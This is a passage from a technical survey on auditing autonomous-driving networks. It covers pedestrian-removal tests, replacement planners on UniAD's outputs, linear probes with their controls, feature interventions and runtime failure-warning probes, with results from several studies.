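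In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) blanked out one road user at a time inside SparseDrive, a test that requires access to the network's internals. Road users who could physically affect the car moved the plan 9.5 times as much on average as those who couldn't. But that average hides individual frames in which the most influential irrelevant road user moved the plan as much as a relevant one did.

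### Removing pedestrians from camera images

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested six published driving networks on edited real camera images. Three were planners related to TransFuser, and three were vision-language-action models, including Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5. In 246 recorded scenes from Singapore with a pedestrian near the car's path, they erased the pedestrian and filled in the background. In a second edit, they kept the pedestrian and darkened the image to look like night.

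The recording car was standing still in most of these scenes, so an unchanged plan was usually correct. To get cases that required a response, the team reran the networks with the reported speed set to 4 and 8 metres per second. They selected the 787 cases in which the plan made without the pedestrian would have passed within a metre of where the pedestrian went. They counted a response as avoidance if the pedestrian's presence moved the plan by at least 0.5 metres and added at least 0.5 metres of clearance. Only 15 cases (1.9%) qualified. Adjustments too small to meet these thresholds can't explain the result, because the median change in clearance was at most 0.03 metres for every network.

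Counting changed plans without checking their direction would have made the results look better. In the 121 cases where the plan moved, the pedestrian's presence increased the clearance in 43 and reduced it in 42. SimLingo, a network trained in CARLA, moved its plan more often than the other five networks combined, but it moved towards the pedestrian 32 times and away only 13 times.

In a second set of frames, from nuScenes, removing the pedestrian moved the plans only 0.23 to 0.47 times as far as darkening the image did. DiffusionDrive planned to drive 37% faster in the darkened images. The team also scored how much safer each plan was because the pedestrian was visible, on a scale from −1 to 1. The networks scored between 0.00 and 0.10, and the human drivers' recorded paths scored 0.57.

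This is strong evidence that these plans made little use of the pedestrian in these frames, but weaker evidence about how the networks would drive. The test was open-loop, so a network could not brake on the next frame. The artificial speeds may also have distorted some networks' plans. AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5 take several successive images as input, and a reported speed of 8 metres per second contradicts images from a car that was standing still.

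The team did not record forecasts, so an unchanged plan could mean either that the network missed the pedestrian or that it predicted the pedestrian's path but the plan didn't use the prediction. An auditor who logs the forecast in the same test can often tell which happened.

In *SparseWAM*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result for their own network. Its internal representation of the scene responds strongly when they remove the car ahead or insert a pedestrian, and much less when they change the weather or lighting. But they measured the representation, which can respond to a pedestrian even if the plan doesn't.

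### When the edit itself is at fault

If enough of a pedestrian remains in the image after removal, the network still detects them and correctly keeps the same plan, which can make it seem to ignore pedestrians. In their test of the six networks, Yang and colleagues ran a separate object detector on every image. It found the pedestrian in all the originals, in 8.5% of the images after removal, and in 89.9% of the darkened images. The auditor can exclude images in which the detector still finds the removed pedestrian, but the detector may not react to a leftover shadow.

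A visible flaw in the edit has the opposite effect, because the planner can react to the flaw and appear to be responding to the pedestrian's removal. To estimate this, the team pasted filled-in patches onto empty stretches of road. The patches accounted for 5–17% of the effect of removing a pedestrian. If a removal moves the plan by 0.6 metres and a patch on an empty road moves it by 0.1, most of the response is probably to the pedestrian's absence. If both move it by 0.5 metres, the test can't show whether the planner responded to the pedestrian.

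Contradictory inputs also cause false results. If the auditor erases someone from the front image but leaves them in a side camera's image or in the lidar data, the network still has evidence of them. The team kept only frames in which no other camera had picked up the pedestrian, and deleted the matching lidar points for the one network that uses lidar. If a network stores information between frames, the auditor also has to edit the earlier images.

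Some tools regenerate the whole image, which can change the plan even if the road users stay the same. *Composing Driving Worlds through Disentangled Control for Adversarial Scenario Generation* (2026) therefore compares its edited scenes with generated versions that contain no edit. When it inserts a car into the lane ahead, it scores the plans by collision rate instead of distance from a human path, because there is no recording of what a human driver would have done.

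### A simple braking rule on UniAD's detections

An auditor who replaces the planner doesn't have to judge whether a changed plan is good enough. The auditor gives the network's readable outputs to another planner and runs both planners in the same scenarios. If the other planner avoids a crash that the network's own planner had, the outputs contained enough information to avoid it.

Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in *NeuroNCAP* (2024). They turned 14 nuScenes recordings into simulated streets and placed another car so that it would hit the ego vehicle after about four seconds if neither changed course. The other car stood in the lane, came head-on or crossed from the side. The replacement planner was a very simple rule that kept the ego vehicle's speed constant and braked only when UniAD detected something within two metres of the ego vehicle's centre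 line and less than two seconds ahead.

A run scores 5 points if there is no crash. Otherwise it scores between 0 and 4, depending on how much the planner reduced the impact speed.

| Planner | Average score | Collisions, all scenarios (%) | Standing car (%) | Oncoming car (%) | Crossing car (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking rule on UniAD's detections | 2.65 | 69.9 | 9.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
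| UniAD with its optimiser | 1.84 | 68.7 | 34.8 | 92.4 | 78.8 |
| UniAD without its optimiser | 0.73 | 88.6 | 87.8 | 98.4 | 79.6 |

The rule scored higher than UniAD but crashed about as often. It did much better with stationary cars but always crashed into moving ones, though at lower speeds than UniAD. Because the rule uses no forecasts, its success shows only that UniAD had detected the stationary cars and that UniAD's planner did not use those detections well.

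Comparing UniAD with and without its optimiser gives more evidence about predictions. The optimiser uses UniAD's own occupancy predictions to correct the plan. Adding it cut the rate of collisions with standing cars from 87.8% to 34.8%, so the uncorrected plans must have failed to use some useful predictions. Weng and colleagues found that the same optimiser increased collisions in ordinary recorded scenes. One plausible reason is that most plans in such scenes need no correction, so the optimiser has more chances to make a plan worse than to improve it.

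Ljungbergh and colleagues also checked UniAD's forecasts. When an oncoming car was 15 to 25 metres away, the forecast for three seconds later matched its position in 91% of cases, counting any overlap or a distance under two metres as a match. For crossing cars, the figure was 63%. Without the optimiser, UniAD still hit the oncoming car in 98.4% of runs. Braking alone can't prevent a head-on crash, so a planner would have had to use the forecast to steer out of the way.

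Poor image quality probably didn't cause the crashes, since UniAD detected objects almost equally well in simulated and real images. But the simulator couldn't render moving pedestrians, and the other cars followed fixed paths whatever the ego vehicle did.

### Sixteen textbook planners on UniAD's outputs

A braking rule can't test whether the forecasts are good enough to plan with. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) therefore gives UniAD's outputs to sixteen complete planners built from textbook methods. Each combines one of four ways of finding a path with one of four ways of choosing the motion along it. The planners take as input UniAD's detected objects, forecasts, predicted occupancy and road area, along with the car's own motion and a command such as "left", but they have no detailed map. Each returns six waypoints, which go to the same controller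 UniAD uses.

The tests ran closed-loop on 436 HUGSIM scenarios, most of which contain inserted cars. According to *HUGSIM* (2024), the simulator builds its scenarios from a little over 70 recorded sequences, so many scenarios share a street. The score, from 0 to 100, is the share of the route completed multiplied by an average for safety and comfort.

UniAD's own planner, including its optimiser, scored 32.0. Nine of the sixteen replacements scored higher and seven scored lower. Look reports that six of the gains and two of the losses were larger than two standard errors. The best planner, which scored 41.8, searches for a drivable path around stationary obstacles, then optimises steering and speed while checking the forecast positions of moving cars. A planner with a different path search and the same optimisation scored 41.0, so the high score doesn't depend on one particular combination.

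The auditor should try several replacement planners, because one that fails on the network's outputs may just be a bad planner. An auditor who had tried only the planner that scored 26.2 might have concluded that UniAD's planner was already making full use of its forecasts. Open-loop results are a poor guide to choosing a replacement. The planner closest to the human path on nuScenes scored only 34.9 on HUGSIM.

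### Detection, forecasts and general driving

The gain of the best textbook planner depended strongly on what the inserted car did:

| What the inserted car does | Gain in score | Standard error of the gain | Best textbook planner | UniAD's planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | +18.8 | 4.2 | 45.4 | 26.6 |
| Comes towards the ego vehicle | +17.8 | 4.1 | 30.3 | 12.5 |
| Crosses the road | +15.1 | 8.0 | 37.1 | 22.0 |
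| Drives the same way | +10.8 | 3.4 | 54.9 | 44.0 |
| No car inserted | +8.1 | 3.0 | 67.4 | 59.3 |
| Steers at the ego vehicle | −1.0 | 2.8 | 12.9 | 13.9 |

UniAD's planner hit the standing car in 31 of 80 scenarios, and the textbook planner hit it in 13. This gain is mainly evidence about detection. A planner that has located a standing car hardly needs a forecast, because the car will still be there in three seconds. HUGSIM also doesn't penalise driving in the oncoming lane, which makes it easier to go around an obstacle.

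The gain with oncoming cars is more relevant to forecasts, because the textbook planner checks its path against each moving car's forecast position at every time step. The forecasts must have helped, or at least done no harm. But an oncoming car often keeps its speed and direction, so a planner could extend its motion in a straight line without any learned forecast. Look's planners used such constant-velocity forecasts in separate tests with perfect object data, and the best came within three points of a leading rule-based planner on one set of nuPlan scenarios. To find out what UniAD's forecasts add, the auditor could replace them with constant-velocity ones on HUGSIM and see whether the score falls.

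The textbook planner gained 8.1 points even without an inserted car, so part of the improvement doesn't depend on inserted cars. The gain with oncoming cars is 9.7 points larger. If the two estimates are independent, the standard error of this difference is about 5.1 points, so the extra gain is likely but not certain.

There was no gain in scenarios where other cars steer at the ego vehicle. UniAD's forecasts don't show these cars turning, so a planner that relies on the forecasts has no reason to avoid them. In the largest losses, UniAD's planner drove faster and had already passed when the other car arrived, while the slower textbook planner was hit. An auditor who looked only at crashes might mistakenly conclude that UniAD's planner had predicted the turns rather than passed early.

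### What the crashes say about UniAD's planner

UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. The best textbook planner completed the route in 31 of those runs (17%) and hit a car in 131 (72%). The other 20 ended differently, for example because the car left the route.

Look attributes the 31 crashes to UniAD's planner, which is the most likely explanation. However, the two planners used the same frozen network but did not receive identical outputs from it. Once one car is slower or further to the right, its cameras record different images, and UniAD may detect the other vehicle earlier or forecast its motion better. To check a particular crash, the auditor can give the textbook planner the outputs UniAD produced shortly before its own planner crashed, and see whether the resulting plan avoids the other car's recorded path.

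Slower driving could also explain part of the difference, but it is unlikely to be the main reason. After one second, the textbook planner had reached 2.2 metres per second and UniAD's planner 3.5. But the gain was smallest (4.0 points) in the scenarios where the textbook planner was much slower over the first four seconds, and largest (14.6 points) where the two speeds were similar. These groups contain different scenarios, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

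We don't know why both planners crashed in 131 of the runs, because Look did not run the textbook planner on the simulator's true object positions. If, for example, that planner had completed 90 of those runs when given the other cars' true positions and future paths, then UniAD's outputs would have been too poor for it in those 90. In the other 41, the crash might have been unavoidable, or the textbook planner might not have been capable of avoiding it.

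Even where the forecasts were good, a crash doesn't show that UniAD's planner ignored them. It may have used them badly, for instance by moving aside too little or too late. The planner receives query features instead of the decoded paths, so it may have had the same information in a form it could not use well. In each of the 31 runs, the auditor can use scene editing to remove the other car shortly before the crash, then run UniAD again. If the plan stays the same, the planner wasn't using that car at all. If the plan changes, the planner responded to the car, but not well enough to avoid it.

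Look tested only UniAD, which dates from 2023, and newer networks may have better planners. The method also requires a network that outputs both detections and forecasts, so it can't be used on DrivoR, which outputs neither. HUGSIM inserts only cars, so these results don't show whether any of the planners would have stopped for the pedestrian behind the van.

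## Probing and changing the hidden features

When a network outputs no forecasts, as with DrivoR, scene edits and replacement planners reveal little about what it predicts other road users will do. An auditor with access to the hidden features can use a probe to look for these predictions, then alter the features to test whether the plan depends on them.

### Training a linear probe

Suppose the auditor wants to know whether a network holds information about where the car in the next lane will be in two seconds. The auditor freezes the network's weights and runs it on thousands of recorded scenes. For each vehicle, the auditor saves the features from one layer, say 128 numbers, and looks up in the recording where that vehicle was two seconds later. The auditor then divides the area around the ego vehicle into a grid of 64 cells and labels the saved features with the cell that contains this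 later position.

The probe then learns to name the right cell from the features. A linear probe gives each cell $k$ the probability

$$P(k \mid \mathbf{g}) = \frac{e^{\mathbf{w}_k \cdot \mathbf{g} + b_k}}{\sum_j e^{\mathbf{w}_j \cdot \mathbf{g} + b_j}}$$

where $\mathbf{g}$ is the list of features, $\mathbf{w}_k$ is a list of 128 learned weights for that cell, and $b_k$ is a learned constant. The whole probe has 64 × 128 = 8,192 weights, plus the constants. Finally, the auditor tests it on scenes that it did not see in training.

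Those scenes should come from different drives. Two frames a tenth of a second apart are almost identical, so a probe that has memorised one of them will also be right about the other. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, held out entire drives for this reason when they trained probes on camera-based planners.

Auditors keep probes simple because a powerful one could compute the forecast itself. But if the features contain a vehicle's current position and velocity, even a linear probe can extend the vehicle's path in a straight line for two seconds by adding twice the velocity to the position. A high score therefore doesn't establish that the network predicts anything, and the auditor needs controls.

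### Raw inputs, untrained networks and random labels

One control is a probe trained on the raw input, which measures how much a linear classifier can predict without the network. Another is a probe trained on the features of an untrained network with the same design. Even with random weights, the network's layers mix the inputs, which can make some information easier to extract with a linear probe.

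Suppose the auditor gets these results:

| What the probe reads | Correct cell (%) |
|---|---|
| Raw input | 44 |
| Features of the untrained network | 47 |
| Features of the trained network | 58 |

Training the network accounts for 11 percentage points here. Most of the 58% needs no learned prediction at all.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, added a control for what a probe can memorise. They trained probes on a language model to name each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

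| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was barely more accurate on the real task, but it could memorise almost anything. Judging layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the language model's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

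Driving scenes have no vocabulary, so an auditor has to assign the random labels to something other than words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), another study of language models, assigns them to positions in a chain of reasoning steps. In a second control, it keeps the real labels but shuffles them among cases at the same position. The driving equivalent would be to shuffle the later cells of vehicles that are now in the same cell. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can learn that most vehicles in that cell go straight on, but not which of them will turn off. If a probe trained on the real labels does clearly better, the features contain information about where a vehicle is going that its current cell doesn't provide.

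Shuffling single frames would also disrupt the smooth motion of each vehicle, which would make the control too easy to beat. *Refit the Probe* (2026) avoids a similar problem by swapping the labels of whole sequences, and an auditor could swap whole vehicle tracks between scenes.

Control tasks can mislead too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the features encode the property. But in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74.48% on random parts of speech, which made it look the least selective, although a different test had suggested the opposite. The random labels depend on the word's identity, which the features contain, so a high control score isn't due to the probe alone. The same applies to random labels assigned to a vehicle's current cell.

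### Why a probe's success or failure is not enough

In the invented network with two features, a probe could read the gap to the car in front perfectly from feature 1, but the plan doesn't use that feature.

Something similar happens in real networks. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) examines robot controllers that take images and instructions as input. Probes read grounding, roughly the link between the task and what the robot currently observes, with over 99% accuracy. The researchers therefore located the fault later in the network, in the part that produces the robot's actions. In one driving scene, Motzkus and Bernhard found that the internal features with the highest values were often not the ones that contributed most to the chosen path's score.

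A failed linear probe is weak evidence that the information is missing. Suppose feature A is +1 if another car is to the left of the ego vehicle and −1 if it is to the right, and feature B is +1 if that car is moving left and −1 if it is moving right. The car is about to cut in when A and B have opposite signs. A linear probe on A and B can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, even though the two features together fully determine whether the car is about to cut in. A later layer of the driving network could easily combine them.

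A small nonlinear probe can check for this, as long as it has the same controls. *Refit the Probe* compared linear and nonlinear probes on artificial symbol-tracking tasks. The nonlinear probe did slightly better where the linear one already worked (0.969 against 0.961 in one layer) and no better where the linear one had largely failed (0.525 against 0.560), which makes it less likely that the linear probe had missed something. The auditor should also try several layers, since information may be easy to read in one and not in the next.

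### Three policies that receive lists of vehicles

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, applied these methods to other vehicles' future positions. They studied three kinds of policy, all trained on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset:

- a behaviour-cloning policy with 1.4 million parameters, which imitates recorded drivers and receives the last five time steps
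- a reinforcement-learning policy with 1.2 million parameters, which receives only the present time step
- SMART, a published imitation-learning model that predicts the paths of many vehicles at once.

The models all take as input lists of vehicles and road points, with properties such as speed and size, rather than camera images. SMART has no ego vehicle, so the researchers chose one vehicle as the ego and treated its nearest neighbour as the other road user.

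The probe's grid has 8 × 8 cells, each 12.5 metres wide, and reaches 50 metres from the ego vehicle in each direction. Separate probes predict positions 1, 2, 3 and 4 seconds ahead. The score is macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each cell and then averages over the cells, so rare cells count as much as common ones. A probe that always predicted the same cell could not score above 1/64, or 1.6%.

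For behaviour cloning, the probes on other vehicles scored below 10%. The same kind of probe scored above 50% on the ego vehicle's future position, so the method can work. However, the ego vehicle is easier to predict because it always starts in the centre of the grid. Jeon and colleagues therefore describe the policy's predictive information about other vehicles as weak.

They also subtracted the score of a probe on the raw input. These are the remaining gains, in percentage points of F1:

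| Training scenes | Behaviour cloning, 1 s ahead | Behaviour cloning, 4 s ahead | Reinforcement learning, 1 s ahead | Reinforcement learning, 4 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 | 4.7 | 2.3 | 7.3 | 6.8 |
| 10,000 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 5.6 | −0.8 |
| 80,000 | 6.1 | 1.6 | – | – |

The gain for behaviour cloning levelled off after 10,000 scenes, around when its driving also stopped improving. SMART's gain was similar at one second but held steady or rose slightly up to four seconds.

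The most surprising result came from the reinforcement-learning policy. As its training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 scenes, the share of drives that reached the goal rose from 87.5% to 98.9% and the vehicle collision rate fell from 6.0% to 2.3%, but its features lost their whole advantage over the raw input for predicting four seconds ahead. Jeon and colleagues suggest that the policy concentrates on the near future. It may also hold the longer-range information in a form that a linear probe can't read. Either way, an auditor can't take better driving as a sign of better long-range prediction.

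The study gives numbers for only one control, the raw input. It gives none for a probe on an untrained network, so some of the gain over raw input could come from the random mixing of inputs that any network does, even without training.

The gains were also uneven. With 10,000 scenes, the behaviour-cloning features improved accuracy at one second by 12.8 percentage points for vehicles driving straight, 8.0 for turning vehicles and 3.5 for reversing ones. Turns and reversing are rare in the recordings. With more training data, the features outperformed the raw input mainly for vehicles that would be close to the ego vehicle a second later. But among nearby vehicles, the gain was not clearly larger for those coming closer than for those moving away.

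The grid is too coarse for some audits. In the van scene, the constant-speed and gently braking plans differ by 5 metres after two seconds, but both are in the cell from 12.5 to 25 metres, so even a perfect probe could not distinguish them. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second covers only 6 metres in four seconds and may stay in one cell the whole time.

### Driving without other vehicles

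Jeon and colleagues then removed a random share of the other vehicles from 10,000 validation scenes. When the ego vehicle was alone, the policies left the road more often and made less progress towards their goals, even though an empty road should be easier. The effect shrank with more training data.

Jeon and colleagues conclude that the policies partly depend on other vehicles in a spurious way. The policies may be using the other vehicles to find the road, or may have had too few empty roads in training, as Roelofs and colleagues suggested for their forecasting models. In the 100 scenes with the largest drop in performance, Jeon and colleagues also probed the ego vehicle's future position. In one example, the lone car collided after about four seconds, and from then on the probe no longer found a coherent path to the goal. The car also collided with the other vehicles present, but the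 probe still found a good path afterwards.

This is evidence that the features of other vehicles affect the driving, but not that the network predicts motion, because a row of parked cars would mark the edge of the road just as well.

### The last second before a collision

A probe can also show when information becomes available. For each grid cell, Jeon and colleagues calculated $(w - a)/a$, where $w$ is the probability the probe gave the cell shortly before a collision and $a$ is the cell's average probability over all validation drives. If a cell's probability rises from its average of 0.02 to 0.05, the result is 1.5, an increase of 150%.

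For behaviour cloning, the increases were weak and scattered at four, three and two seconds before the collision, and they concentrated near the ego vehicle only in the last second. A car travelling at 10 metres per second and braking firmly slows only to 5 metres per second in that time, or to 7.5 if the brakes take half a second to engage. The reinforcement-learning policy showed a similar pattern, but it had so few collisions that many cells fell below the minimum of 100 cases.

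Jeon and colleagues conclude that the policies register the dangerous vehicle too late. That is plausible, but the analysis could exaggerate the delay in two ways. It includes only drives that ended in a collision, so it omits those where the policy detected the danger early and avoided it. Near misses would be a useful comparison. Averaging could also blur an early signal, even if the network predicts each vehicle correctly, because the vehicles are spread over many cells four seconds before a collision.

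An auditor can apply the same method to a single drive by plotting the probability for the cell where the collision later happens. In the van scene, this probability has to rise within the first second. Engineers can also train probes to predict failures directly and run these probes while the car drives.

### Changing one vehicle's predicted position

To test whether the plan depends on the information, Jeon and colleagues used the probe's weights to change the features. The weights for a cell point in the direction in which the features have to move for the probe to consider that cell more likely. The researchers chose one vehicle, $o$, and a new future cell, $l$, and changed the vehicle's features in an early layer:

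$$\mathbf{g}_o' = \mathbf{g}_o + \frac{\alpha}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \mathbf{w}_l^s$$

Here $S$ is the set of time horizons, $|S|$ is how many there are, $\mathbf{w}_l^s$ holds the weights for cell $l$ in the probe for horizon $s$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. They left the other vehicles' features unchanged and let the rest of the network run normally. A second probe then read the ego vehicle's planned position from the features.

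In one type of test, they moved the other vehicle's predicted position into the ego vehicle's path and checked whether the plan changed to avoid it. In the other, they replaced a wrong prediction with the correct one and checked whether the plan improved. They examined 100 validation scenes per policy and discarded unsuitable ones, such as those with only one vehicle.

| Policy | Plan adapted to a changed prediction | Plan improved after a correction | Both types | 95% interval for both |
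|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 | 36 of 59 (61%) | 48–72% |
| Reinforcement learning | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 | 37 of 58 (64%) | 51–75% |
| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 | 40 of 64 (63%) | 50–73% |

The study doesn't give the intervals, but they can be calculated from the counts. For 36 of 59, the usual approximation gives a margin of 1.96 × √(0.61 × 0.39 / 59), or about 12 percentage points either way. The table uses the Wilson formula, which is more reliable for small samples. The three intervals overlap almost completely, so the results are no evidence that one policy responds more often than another. All five corrections for reinforcement learning succeeded, but with so few attempts the interval runs from 57% to 100%.

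The behaviour-cloning policy's response depended on what the change called for. Its plan took a new route in 20 of the 23 cases that called for one and slowed down in 4 of 5, but sped up in only 4 of 15. When the researchers moved the predicted position of the vehicle ahead further away, the planned position often stayed in the same cell. The reinforcement-learning policy responded more evenly, taking a new route in 12 of 21 cases, slowing down in 9 of 16 and speeding up in 11 of 16.

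Jeon and colleagues conclude that predictions about other vehicles causally affect the ego vehicle's plan. The experiment supports a narrower claim, which is that changing one vehicle's features often changes what a probe reads as the plan. There are several reasons for caution:

- The ego vehicle never carried out the changed plans. The second probe learned from unaltered features and may misread altered ones. Letting the policy output its action, and then letting it drive, would avoid the problem.
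- The study reports no success rate for random changes of the same size. It shows a few examples with a randomly chosen cell. In some the plan hardly moved, and in one it turned into a zigzag.
- A vehicle that will be in a cell in one second is often in or near that cell now. The added direction may therefore change the vehicle's apparent present position as well as its predicted one, and the plan may respond to the present position.
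- The published list of inputs includes a goal position for every other vehicle and no present position. This may be a slip, but if it is correct, the policies received information about where the others were going that no sensor could supply.

An unchanged plan would also be hard to interpret, because the network may still use the information but read it from a different direction in the features than the probe does. *Refit the Probe* argues that removing a single probe direction doesn't test whether a network needs the information. The network may hold a second copy elsewhere, which the auditor can look for by training a new probe after the removal.

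### A stronger test in a box-pushing game

Jeon and colleagues took their method from *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025), which studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 board. The network had no built-in planning procedure, but linear probes could predict from its hidden features, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. These probes did far better than probes on the raw board. When the researchers made the player wait for five moves at the start, the predictions became more accurate with each extra round of computation.

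The researchers then built levels with a short route and a long route. Without intervention, the network took the short route. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the features of the squares on the short route, and added a direction pointing along the long route to the features of that route's first square. They counted the intervention as a success only if the player then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the intervention with directions from random probes, scaled to a similar length.

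| What the intervention redirected | Layer | Success with trained probes (%) | Success with random probes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player | 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 |
| The player | 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 |
| The player | 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 |
| A box | 1 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| A box | 2 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| A box | 3 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

This is much better evidence than a second probe's reading, because the outcome is what the player did over a whole level. The last column is a reason for caution about the driving results, because random changes redirected the player in about 30% of levels, and their success varied widely from one random probe to another. If random changes also moved the plan in 30% of Jeon and colleagues' cases, the probe's directions would account for only about half of the 61%.

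Sokoban is a much easier subject than traffic, though. The whole board is visible, nothing moves unless the player moves it, and the probes decode the consequences of the player's own actions. In traffic, a pedestrian can be hidden behind a van and makes their own decision about when to step out.

### Control vectors that change a forecast

Taş and Wagner (2024), in *Words in Motion*, altered the forecasts of three networks that predict road users' paths from recorded tracks and maps. They first used linear probes for simple properties of a road user's motion, such as high or low speed. To make a control vector for speed, they took the differences between the features of fast and slow road users and extracted the main direction those differences share. Adding this vector to the features raises the forecast speed, and subtracting the vector lowers it.

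The forecast speed changed very regularly with the strength of the vector, with a correlation of 0.988 for changes of up to 50% in either direction. The correlation rose to 0.993 when the researchers refined the vector with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the features as a list of values, only a few of which are nonzero at a time. The altered forecasts still tended to fit the road. In one example, the forecast route of a vehicle about to turn right changed when the researchers increased its speed.

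The vector had a more predictable effect in the network with the more accurate speed probe. In the network trained on Waymo data, the probe was right 94.5% of the time, and a straight line explained 97% of the variation in the vector's effect. In the network trained on Argoverse 2 data, the figures were 75.3% and 27.5%. Two networks are too few to establish a rule, but an auditor should expect an intervention to be imprecise where the probe is weak.

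The vectors did not fully isolate the properties they were named for. The speed vector was 11.5 degrees from the acceleration vector and 10.9 degrees from the one that turns a pedestrian into a vehicle. An auditor who adds the speed vector to a pedestrian's features may therefore make the pedestrian look more like a car to the network. If the plan then changes, either the added speed or the resemblance to a car could be the reason. Measuring the angles between vectors for different properties is a quick way to check for this overlap before any intervention.

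These networks do not drive, so the experiment shows that a forecast depends on the altered features but leaves open whether any plan would.

### Networks that drive from camera images

Researchers have begun to alter features inside camera-based planners. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* trained sparse autoencoders on a planner with a single front camera. The researchers first recorded which feature values changed when they edited a red light, a stop sign or a pedestrian into the image. They then increased those values one at a time, without editing the image, and measured how hard the planner braked.

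Braking changed in the direction predicted from the image edit in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The correlation between the two effects was 0.172, so one explains only about 3% of the variation in the other. Some of these values clearly affect braking, but their response to an edited pedestrian is a poor guide to which ones do. About two thirds of the variation in the values came from the route command and the car's own past motion, not from the image. All the tests were open-loop.

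Motzkus and Bernhard used sparse autoencoders on two planners that score candidate paths, GTRS and iPad. In GTRS, they found a group of values that were high when a car was ahead. They replaced each value with its average over the dataset and measured the change in every predicted sub-score. These values had a particularly strong effect on the collision and time-to-collision scores of candidate paths likely to hit the car ahead, as they should. One of them also affected the score for obeying traffic lights, probably because cars often queue at lights. A planner that relies on this link could misjudge a red light when no car is waiting.

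They also report that switching off values linked to errors improved driving scores without retraining. However, inserting the autoencoder can itself alter the driving. The planner scored 0.497 with a version that reproduced 99.5% of the variation in the features, and 0.552 with one that reproduced 99.2%. An auditor has to measure this effect before interpreting any change to the features.

In iPad, removing the rear camera's image did not change the values at all. The planner therefore can't use that camera to anticipate a vehicle approaching from behind. NAVSIM's lenient rule on collisions from behind provides little training signal for learning to do so.

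Other work uses similar terms but tests something else. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) adds probe directions to the features of models that describe a driving scene in words, so the outcome is text rather than a plan. In *CausalVAD* (2026), a "causal intervention" is a module that engineers build into a driving network to make it more robust. Guo and colleagues blanked out whole road users inside SparseDrive, which removes each road user's current position along with any prediction about it.

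As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to have changed only another road user's predicted motion inside a camera- or lidar-based driving network and then measured the effect on the plan, though the tools to do so exist. In UniAD, for example, the planner and forecast decoder share queries. An auditor could choose scenes in which the model predicts that a pedestrian will stay at the kerb, and train a probe on the queries to recognise people who will be in the lane two seconds later. Adding enough of the probe's direction to the pedestrian's query should change the decoded forecast to show the pedestrian stepping into the lane.

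The auditor would then read UniAD's waypoints, and repeat the test with random directions of the same length and with the direction for the pedestrian's present position. If the waypoint at two seconds moved from 20 metres ahead to 16 with the probe's direction, but stayed within half a metre of 20 with the others, that would be good evidence that the plan uses the predicted motion. If the waypoint didn't move with the probe's direction, the planner may be relying on the bird's-eye-view features, which still represent the pedestrian as walking along the kerb. The auditor would have to change those features too, which is harder because they have no separate entry for each pedestrian.

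## Monitoring the car while it drives

The tests described so far take place before a car goes into service. Once it is driving, software can keep reading the network's features and outputs to warn of failures or veto unsafe plans. A warning monitor estimates whether a failure is near and alerts a safety driver, a remote operator or another program. A veto rejects an unsafe plan, and the car follows another plan or stops. An unnecessary warning wastes someone's attention, but an unnecessary veto changes how the car drives and can itself be dangerous, for example if the car stops on a fast road.

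### A probe trained to recognise coming failures

Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained linear probes to warn of failures up to two seconds ahead. They labelled a frame positive if a collision, a red-light or stop-sign violation or a departure from the route followed within two seconds. The driving network's features come in elements, each describing another road user, the ego vehicle or part of the map, and the probe has separate weights for each of these sources. It gives every element a score $\ell_n$ and pools the $N$ scores into a risk $r$ between 0 and 1:

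$$g = \log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} e^{\ell_n}\right), \qquad r = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}$$

Suppose nine elements score −4 and one, a car about to cut in, scores 3. A plain average would be −3.3, which means a risk of 4%. The formula gives 0.7 and a risk of 67%, so a single dangerous road user can trigger a warning. But with 90 more harmless elements at −4, the risk falls to 18%, even though the car is just as dangerous. An auditor should check whether adding harmless road users to a scene suppresses a warning.

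Liang and colleagues ran DriveTransformer, UniAD and VAD on the 220 routes of Bench2Drive. They used 132 for training, 44 for choosing settings and 44 for testing. For comparison, they adapted three monitors that work from the networks' outputs. Temporal consistency measures how much recent plans and controls have changed. Task-Aware Risk uses the states and trajectories of nearby road users to generate alternative traffic situations and estimates how these would affect the current plan. Task-Relevant Failure Detection similarly compares the plan's cost across the alternative forecasts.

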